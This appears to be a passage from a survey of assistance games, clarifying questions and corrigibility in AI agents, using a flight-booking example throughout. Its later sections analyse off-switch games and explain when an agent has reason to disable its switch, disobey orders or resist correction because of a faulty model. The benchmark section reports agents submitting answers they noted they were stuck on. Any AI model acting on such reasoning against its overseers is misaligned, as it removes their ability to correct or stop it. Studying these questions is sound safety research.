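The same problem could arise on a booking site. Suppose users who mind layovers always open the details of fare B, and users who care only about price open them half the time out of curiosity. An agent that starts with a 0.25 probability that the user minds layovers raises it to 0.40 after the click. That is below the 0.44 at which it should buy B, so it buys A. Users could avoid this if they could also type what they want.

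### The cost of computing a good policy

Even when the user's behaviour is fixed and known, finding the agent's best policy can be extremely hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems. But their proof uses unusual cases in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

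They found a much easier class of games, in which the user is competent, accepts useful help and can ignore useless help without being worse off. In these games, a simple rule that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as an agent that knows the goal. One version's losses grow at most with the logarithm of the number of goals, so squaring that number only doubles the bound. Suggesting a folder fits this description, but buying a ticket doesn't, because the user can't ignore a charge on their card.

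For games in which the user also adapts, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the agent needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not the full history. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the user is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, users acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted their actions as teaching. But the games remained small, and before 2025 none had more than about 20 possible goals.

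### Building houses in Minecraft

In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, a user and an agent build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the user can see the plan of the house, and the game has more than 10^400 possible goals. The players earn a point for each correct block they place or wrong block they remove, and they lose one for each mistake.

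PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, failed. The agent didn't know the plan, so early in training it mostly put blocks in the wrong place and lost points. As a result, it learned to do almost nothing. Even after a lot of tuning, the best version built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and produces four things:

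- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house
- a prediction of what the user will do next
- a set of promising actions for the agent
- an estimate of how many more points the two will score

The agent uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations and picks an action that tends to turn out well. Training improves the predictions, which improves the choices.

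In the first test, a simulated user that had learned by imitating people completed 70.8% of a house alone, using 200 actions to place and break blocks. Together, the user and the AssistanceZero agent completed 79.8%, and the user's actions fell to 158. The agent built 27% of the house.

The researchers then switched to a more realistic simulated user and compared AssistanceZero with agents trained more like today's language models.

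| Agent | House completed | User's actions | Built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the user's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once alone, once with the imitating agent, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in varying order and without being told which helper they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating agent and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

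This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. It doesn't show that they beat training on approval, because the researchers left out that comparison, thinking people would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The task is also easier than the number of goals suggests, since the agent can predict each part of the house separately, and houses have walls and roofs in predictable places. And every user had a complete plan on the screen, which few people have when they book a holiday.

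### What the agent assumes about its user

Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an agent needs some assumption about how people choose still applies in an assistance game, where the agent assumes that the user follows a particular policy. An agent that expects the wrong policy will misread what the user does, as the block-building robots did.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents with eight different simulated users. Two were programs that had learned to build houses as efficiently as possible. These two programs finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. They were also poor at predicting what people would do. Agents trained with them helped the other simulated users least.

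Programs that only imitated people predicted their actions well, but small errors built up. After 20 minutes, the best of these programs had finished 71% of a house, while people had finished 95%. The most useful simulated users combined imitation with planning, and the one the researchers chose finished 91%.

The data for this came from only five people building 18 houses, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to do the same elsewhere. But they were all doing one narrow task with a known goal.

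The model also assumes that the user knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead studies a user who is still finding out what they like.

### Learning to work together

A user and an agent could also start with no shared understanding and develop one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods for this that come with a guarantee. In each round, the user has a preference and takes an action. The agent sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward.

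The benchmark is the fixed pair of policies that would have done best in hindsight. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs, far too many to try them all.

In the researchers' method, the user works out a good pair of policies from past rounds, one for each player, and follows their own. For each action the user might take, the agent tracks which response has earned the most reward recently. The user rarely changes policy, so the agent has time to catch up after each change.

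Over enough rounds, the average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have earned. Halving the remaining shortfall per round takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or roughly four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the user announce a change of policy. The researchers proved that no efficient method can guarantee a share above 63% unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true. A particular game may still go much better.

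The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Each round is a single exchange, with no longer task to plan.
- The preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the agent does.
- The agent sees the reward after every round.
- The user follows the researchers' algorithm.

The last two requirements are the hardest to meet. A travel agent rarely finds out how much a passenger minded the layover, and people don't choose flights by running an optimisation over all their previous trips. The agent's half of the method is more practical, because the agent needs to know only its own actions, the user's actions and the reward that followed.

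### From games to language models

Lawrence Chan, whose 2019 paper was about users who are still learning, looks back on this research in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. Chan thinks assistance games never caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and because the theory was not very fruitful. Developers instead trained models on human preferences in a much cruder way, with no user acting alongside the AI.

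The Minecraft results weaken the first of these complaints, at least for tasks where a program can check every step. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model with an assistance game. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written task description hidden from the assistant. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests, some also hidden from the user, so that the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed.

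They have not tried it, and the simulated user may be the weak point. In Gröner and Chiou's writing experiment, a language model playing the user had stronger and more consistent preferences than real people. An assistant trained with such a partner could learn to expect clear hints from users who give none.

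## When to ask, and what to ask

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before it continues. The flight agent could find out with one question whether its user would pay $150 to avoid 17 hours of waiting. But each question takes the user's time, and an agent that asked about everything would save the user no work, so the agent needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption.

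### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz gave such a rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). It guided LookOut, a Microsoft research program that scanned each email a user opened and offered to put meetings in their calendar. LookOut used the words in the message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then create an appointment, ask the user whether they wanted one, or do nothing.

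Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want one, then:

expected value of an option = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if not wanted)

The program picks the option with the highest expected value. The table uses invented values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
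|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 75%, and create the appointment when it is above 75%. If the user is busy and a question is worth only 0.5 either way, asking is never the best option, so the program should do nothing below 53% and create the appointment above it. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

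LookOut was designed to make its mistakes less disruptive. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew after a while, waiting longer when it estimated that the user probably wanted help. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. In the same way, a flight agent could show both fares side by side instead of guessing.

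### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before acting. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for a question in a form that amounts to:

value of a question = E[ expected reward of the best action after the answer ] − expected reward of the best action now

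Here E averages over the answers the user might give. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the user's time and annoyance.

After one past purchase, the flight agent's belief that the user minds layovers was 0.73, and buying B had an expected loss of about $40. A question that reveals whether the user minds layovers removes that loss, so it is worth asking if the interruption would bother the user less than losing $40. When the belief is 0.5, the expected loss is $75. It peaks at about $84 when the belief is 0.44, where the two fares look equally good, and falls towards zero as the agent becomes sure either way.

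The table shows what the agent should do at each level of belief, depending on what the question costs the user.

| Cost of asking | Buy A if belief is below | Ask if belief is between | Buy B if belief is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| $20 | 0.11 | 0.11 and 0.87 | 0.87 |
| $40 | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $84 or more | 0.44 | never | 0.44 |

The last column lets the agent buy B without asking once it is sure enough. Zhao and colleagues' standard forbids this for a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that follows it must either ask or buy A as instructed. At a belief of 0.73, buying A has an expected loss of $139. Limiting what the agent may do on a guess therefore gives it more reason to ask, because the question is now worth up to $139 instead of $40.

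### Questions that change the action

A question is useless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. If both flights have window and aisle seats, asking which seat the user prefers doesn't help the agent choose a fare, though it may help later. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The second question matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, even though it sounds trivial.

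Even an informative answer can leave the action unchanged. Suppose the agent asks "Do you care about comfort?" and 80% of the time the answer correctly indicates whether the user minds layovers. At even odds, this vague question is worth about $41, just over half as much as one that reveals the preference with certainty. If the agent's belief that the user minds layovers is already 0.88, the question is worth nothing, because even a "no" would lower the belief only to 0.65, and B would still be the better guess.

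The wording should also match the choice the agent faces. A user who would pay $5 to avoid each hour of layover can truthfully answer yes to "Do you mind long layovers?", even though fare A is $65 better for them. Asking "Would you pay $150 more to cut the layover from 20 hours to 3?" avoids this mistake, but the agent can ask it only after it has searched for fares.

### Asking about side effects

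An agent may also need to know what else it is allowed to change while doing the task. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The user knows which of these changes are acceptable, but the robot doesn't, so it treats each one as forbidden until the user allows it.

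The robot finds out which changes are worth asking about by planning under different assumptions:

1. It plans as if every uncertain change were allowed. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. It plans as if the carpet were off limits. The best route now opens a door and moves a box, so both go on the list.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of listed items forbidden, until no new ones appear.

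The list leaves out a third box and another door because no answer about them could change the robot's plan. The same test applies to the aisle seat.

The list may still be too long to ask the user about in full, so Zhang and colleagues let the robot ask once about a fixed number of items. The robot chooses the set that limits its worst-case regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking about another set of the same size, and the worst case is the combination of permissions that makes this difference largest.

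Suppose the flight agent has two ways to save its user money. Spending the user's loyalty points would save $100. Flying a day earlier with another airline would save $250, but the agent would have to move a meeting and open an account in the user's name. If the agent can ask about only one item, it should ask about the points, because the earlier flight requires permission for both the meeting and the account. The table shows what happens if it can ask about two.

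| The agent asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting and account | The user would allow only the points | $100 |
| Points and meeting | The user would allow the meeting and account, but not the points | $250 |
| Points and account | The user would allow the meeting and account, but not the points | $250 |

If the agent can ask about two items, it should drop the points and ask about the meeting and the account. Keeping the points, which are the best single item to ask about, and adding a second item would give the wrong pair.

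This method doesn't need probabilities, which helps when the agent has no good basis for estimating them, but it can waste questions when the agent does. If there is only a 10% chance that the user would allow both the move and the account, asking about that pair saves $25 on average. If there is a 90% chance that the user would let the agent spend points, asking about the points saves $90 on average. The method also assumes that the agent can predict every side effect of its plans, which is easier in a simulated building than on the internet.

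Sometimes the agent has no plan that it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to minimize the number of side effects the agent has to ask about before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Whether agents notice the gaps

None of these rules helps an agent that doesn't realise anything is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, test whether agents notice. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. People edited each task to create between three and five gaps, for a total of 1,131:

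- 42% are missing details, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick.
- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which people list differently.
- 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names southern ones.

The agent can ask a simulated person questions. If a question targets one of the gaps, the person supplies the missing information. Otherwise, the person replies "irrelevant question". Reviewers rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. They also kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

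Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it saw only the request.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

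An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. Unlike the value of information, Ask-F1 weights every gap equally. Equal weighting is reasonable here because any unresolved gap makes the task fail. It would suit the flight agent less well, since a question about seats would count as much as one about layovers.

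The table gives results for four models from early 2026, in percent. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
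| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The models could complete most tasks when they had the necessary information, which they could have got by asking. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that the project's notes described as nonexistent. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third were relevant.

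Trinh and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, which did much better on programming, passing 32% of those tasks, and passed 27% of the database tasks. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores reflect early 2026. Every task contains gaps, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions about a complete request.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and told them to ask questions, so they did not have to notice that a question was needed. Its 100 tasks came from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client to question, 49% after questioning one, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67% after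 asking questions.

So even when agents know they should ask, they don't ask about everything that matters. They can also misunderstand the replies. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on about 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

### Training agents to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. During training, it gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also gained points equal to the fraction of gaps it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75. They trained separate versions on 120 tasks of each kind and tested them on 30 new ones.

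Both precision and recall improved, and the model passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general skill of spotting what it couldn't resolve alone. The transfer is encouraging, but both kinds of task used the same question tool and had gaps built to the same rules, whereas a travel agent's conversations would differ much more.

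The points also determine how much weight the user's time gets. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question earns 0.55 points in total, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A designer who considered interruptions more of a burden would need a larger penalty.

A relevant question is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about incomplete software bug reports, and counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually share an error message or say which version of Python they have, but probably can't describe the order in which the program's parts run. Similarly, the shop owner in TiGanEval couldn't have told the agent what was in the payment logs.

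Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions about bug reports. The reward gave equal weight to whether a question asked for something not already in the report, was specific to that bug, was answerable, and sought the kinds of information that most helped a coding agent fix bugs. Error messages and similar details about the failure helped most. The table shows how a separate coding agent did on 250 bug reports, with a language model supplying the user's answers.

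| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed about two fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. On one bug report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none. Overall, though, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as GPT-5's.

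Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant for users with limited patience. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details and rewarded the assistant for recovering them through questions. When it could ask one question per hidden detail and a simulated user answered them all, it recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. When it couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

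They then tested it with 76 people, who tried to get an AI system to reproduce a photograph they could see. The assistant kept asking questions until the person told it to stop. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the original. People also finished sooner with the trained assistant, in about 7 minutes instead of 9, although they read and wrote more words because the questions and answers were longer.

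The assistant was worse at deciding when it had asked enough. In the simulations, trained versions that could choose when to stop recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than those that had to ask one question per hidden detail. In the study with people, users decided when to stop. They also had a clear target to look at, which someone planning a holiday doesn't have.

### When an answer comes too late

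The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing information from tasks and giving it to the agent at different points. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment measures the value of an answer at each point, regardless of whether an agent would have asked for it.

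The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The agent doesn't know what to produce when the goal is missing, or which data to use when an input is missing.

| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
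| Input, short tool-use tasks | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their code repair results contradict this, since even the latest answers were better than none. Each row rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. A third set of tasks, in office work, was so hard that timing made little visible difference.

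Their explanation is that an agent gradually commits itself. If C is the fraction of its actions so far that depended on the missing information, then:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

When an agent books a non-refundable flight, nearly all the commitment comes at payment. The agent can compare fares for an hour without losing anything, but once it has paid, the user's answer to a question about layovers comes too late to help with that trip.

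Gulati and colleagues also tracked when models asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the results of the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude typically asked too late to benefit much if the goal was missing. Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't guarantee better results.

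Agents in HiL-Bench couldn't see most gaps until they had started, but an agent can still ask early if it explores before committing to anything. It can read files or search for fares, ask about what it finds, and only then start building or buying. Freelancers' clients also tend to settle requirements early. In the conversations behind SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange.

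### How often the user wants to be asked

Users differ in how much they mind being asked a question, and they rarely tell an agent how much they mind. One traveller might happily answer five questions about a flight, while another would rather lose $50 than read a message during a meeting. At a belief of 0.73, the question about layovers is worth $40, so by the simple rule the agent should ask the first traveller and not the second. How often someone wants to be asked is therefore also a latent preference, which the agent has to infer or ask about.

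*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can infer such preferences. It covers 14 features of an interaction, including how often the agent asks for confirmation and how fast it moves, with 31 possible settings. A language model plays a user with one of these settings but is not allowed to state it. For example, a user who likes to move fast might give the whole task in one short message. The test records each request for confirmation as an action, like a search or a payment, so it can compare the agent's questions with what that user would have wanted.

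Other language models then rated the interactions from 1 to 5 on seven measures, such as efficiency and mental effort. Taking the user's preferences into account raised the average rating for all four models tested. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 3.75 to 4.19 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.18 to 3.55, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 gained less than 4%. The judge models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's ratings (0.52 to 0.78). However, the users were simulated, and real people may give less obvious hints or want to be asked more questions about money than about seats.

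Letting users say how often they want to be asked may be easier. LookOut let users set the two probabilities at which it would start asking and acting, respectively. Few people could choose such numbers well for an agent booking a flight, but people could answer "Should I check with you before spending more than $100 extra?" The answer would apply to many purchases, so the question could be worth asking even if it helped little with the first one.

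An agent doesn't have permission to guess just because the user dislikes questions. Suppose the traveller who would pay $50 to avoid an interruption has said only "buy the cheapest", and the agent may not buy B without asking. At a belief of 0.73, buying A has an expected loss of $139, which is more than $50, so the agent should interrupt even this traveller.

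## Why an agent would accept being stopped or corrected

When an agent asks a question, it chooses to involve the user. Users may also want to step in when the agent hasn't asked, for example because they see it is about to pay for the wrong flight. An agent that only pursues a goal has a reason to stop them, even without a survival instinct, because it can't buy the ticket once someone has switched it off.

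Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let the people responsible for it stop, correct or change it. Designers can try to produce it by keeping the agent unsure of what the user wants, so that the user gives it information by pressing the off switch. They can also have the agent serve the user's wish to stay in control, or build in a rule that it must stop when told.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the first approach with a robot, a person and an off switch that the robot can disable. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

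- act without waiting for the person, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

Suppose the user already has a ticket to Washington, and the agent could move them to an earlier flight. The change is worth $100 to them if they are free that morning and costs them $200 if they would miss a family event. The agent estimates a 60% chance that they are free. Acting is therefore worth 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $200, or −$20 on average, and switching itself off is worth $0. If the agent defers to a user who always decides correctly, the user allows the change only when it helps, so deferring is worth 0.6 × $100, or $60 on average.

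Deferring to someone who always decides correctly can never be worse than the agent's other options:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never below U or zero, so its average can't be below the average of U or zero. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action might help but might also do harm. A clarifying question has value for the same reason, and here the user's decision is the answer.

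This works only if the user's decision depends on U. If a faulty switch stopped half of all actions at random, leaving it connected would be worth −$10 in the example, which is worse than switching off. An agent that treats its user as a random interruption therefore has no reason to keep the switch working.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the user decides wrongly with probability e, whether the change would help or harm them:

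value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 100 − 0.4 × e × 200 = 60 − 140e

This stays above zero until e reaches about 0.43, so the agent should leave the decision even to a user who is wrong four times in ten. If the agent is 90% sure that the change will help, acting is worth $70 and deferring is worth 90 − 110e dollars, so acting is the better choice once e passes about 0.18.

| Agent's belief that the change will help | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the user never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
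|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$20 | $60 | 43% |
| 90% | $70 | $90 | 18% |
| 99% | $97 | $99 | 2% |

An agent has less incentive to defer the more confident it is. At 99% confidence, it gains only $2 by deferring to a user who is never wrong, and it should ignore a user who is wrong even one time in forty.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person's instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a car to ignore an adult if it wrongly judged the adult to be as unreliable as a toddler.

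People also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With the earlier beta of 0.01 per dollar, the exponential choice formula implies that the user would allow a change worth $100 to them 73% of the time and one that costs them $200 only 12% of the time. If the agent is 60% confident that a change is beneficial, deferring to this user is worth about $34 and is still its best option. At 90% confidence, deferring is worth about $63, less than the $70 from acting.

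For a bell-shaped belief about U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive to defer has two parts:

incentive = variance of the belief × sensitivity − |mean of the belief| × chance of a correction

Let U be the action's value to the person, in dollars. The agent should defer when its uncertainty about U and the person's sensitivity to U together outweigh what the agent would expect to lose if corrections came at random. Sensitivity is the average rise in the chance that the person allows the action for each extra dollar of U. A correction means that the person overrides the agent's best guess.

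*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, including users who make one kind of mistake more often than the other. At the original 60% belief, deferring to a user who never blocks a helpful change but lets half of the harmful ones through is worth $60 − $40, or $20. Deferring to a user who allows everything is worth −$20, the same as acting without asking, so the off switch protects nobody even if the agent always defers.

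A designer might make an agent more willing to defer by lowering its confidence, but this can make the agent less useful. Suppose a change gains $100 for each user it helps and loses $200 for each user it harms. It helps 90% of users, but the designer makes the agent assume 60%. The agent then defers to users, who misjudge the change 30% of the time. Deferring is worth an average of $57 per user, while acting would have been worth $70. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent's value to people peaked when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In their simulations, making the agent more willing to defer reduced that value more as the number of possible actions grew.

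They also point out that the off switch is the agent's only source of information in this game. A real agent might be able to disable the switch, read the user's calendar and then decide for itself. Waiting for the user also costs nothing in the game, but if an interruption cost the user more than $20, an agent with 90% confidence would do better to act than to wait, even if the user never made mistakes.

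### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) questions whether people should want an agent that always obeys them. In the paper's model, a person orders an action at each step. The robot infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, taking into account that people sometimes give poor ones.

If its assumptions are right, such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better if the person is imperfect, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway. People who make worse decisions eventually gain more from a robot that overrules them, though the robot takes longer to learn from their orders.

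Relying on uncertainty to keep an agent corrigible is a problem because the agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. An AI travel agent that defers to its user in its first month may have little reason to do so by its third year.

Milli and colleagues then gave robots wrong assumptions about what mattered to the person. Robots that failed to consider features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but they still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually learned to ignore those features.

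A feature missing from the agent's model could easily affect a flight purchase. Suppose the model covers only price and layovers, and assumes that nobody likes paying more or waiting longer. The user orders a $1,400 flight with a 5-hour layover because a friend lives in the stopover city. Fare B is cheaper and has a shorter layover, so no value the user might place on an hour of their time can explain the order. The agent treats the order as a mistake and buys Fare B instead.

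As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues had the robot obey its first ten orders whatever it inferred from them. For each order, the robot checked whether what it inferred from that order alone would have led it to follow the order. A robot with the right features would almost always have done so. If the robot often would not have, it was probably missing features, so it kept obeying after the first ten orders. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

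For the check, the robot must infer the preferences that make the person's orders most likely, ignoring its prior belief. This method is at least as obedient to a first order as any other that Milli and colleagues considered. It also chooses the same actions if the robot misjudges how reliable the person is, unlike the theoretically best method. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

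### When the agent's model is wrong

People want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong, and the fault may be in the model that is supposed to make the agent defer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses a small example to make this objection to the off-switch result.

A robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 points for half of users and −50 for the other half. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 54 points to the second group and takes it whatever the user says. In 5% of cases, a faulty robot is paired with a user from the second group, which lowers the overall average by 2.5 points. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9 points to the average, so it stays below zero whatever strategy users follow.

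Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 54, so it carries on. The theorem behind the off-switch game is correct, but it assumes that the agent has the right belief given its evidence. Carey notes that a mistaken prior belief would cause the same problem. Carey also argues that watching the user for longer doesn't help in these cases, because the agent's belief won't converge on what the user wants.

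The flight change shows how much an error like this could cost. Suppose 60% of users would benefit, but the agent puts the chance at 99%, and users err 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth $97 and deferring about $89, so it acts. In fact, acting loses $20 on average, while deferring would gain $46.

### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that the best agent sometimes bypasses even a person who never makes a mistake with the information they have.

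In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent doesn't. The agent has code that works on only one version, and it knows which. The four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

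| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

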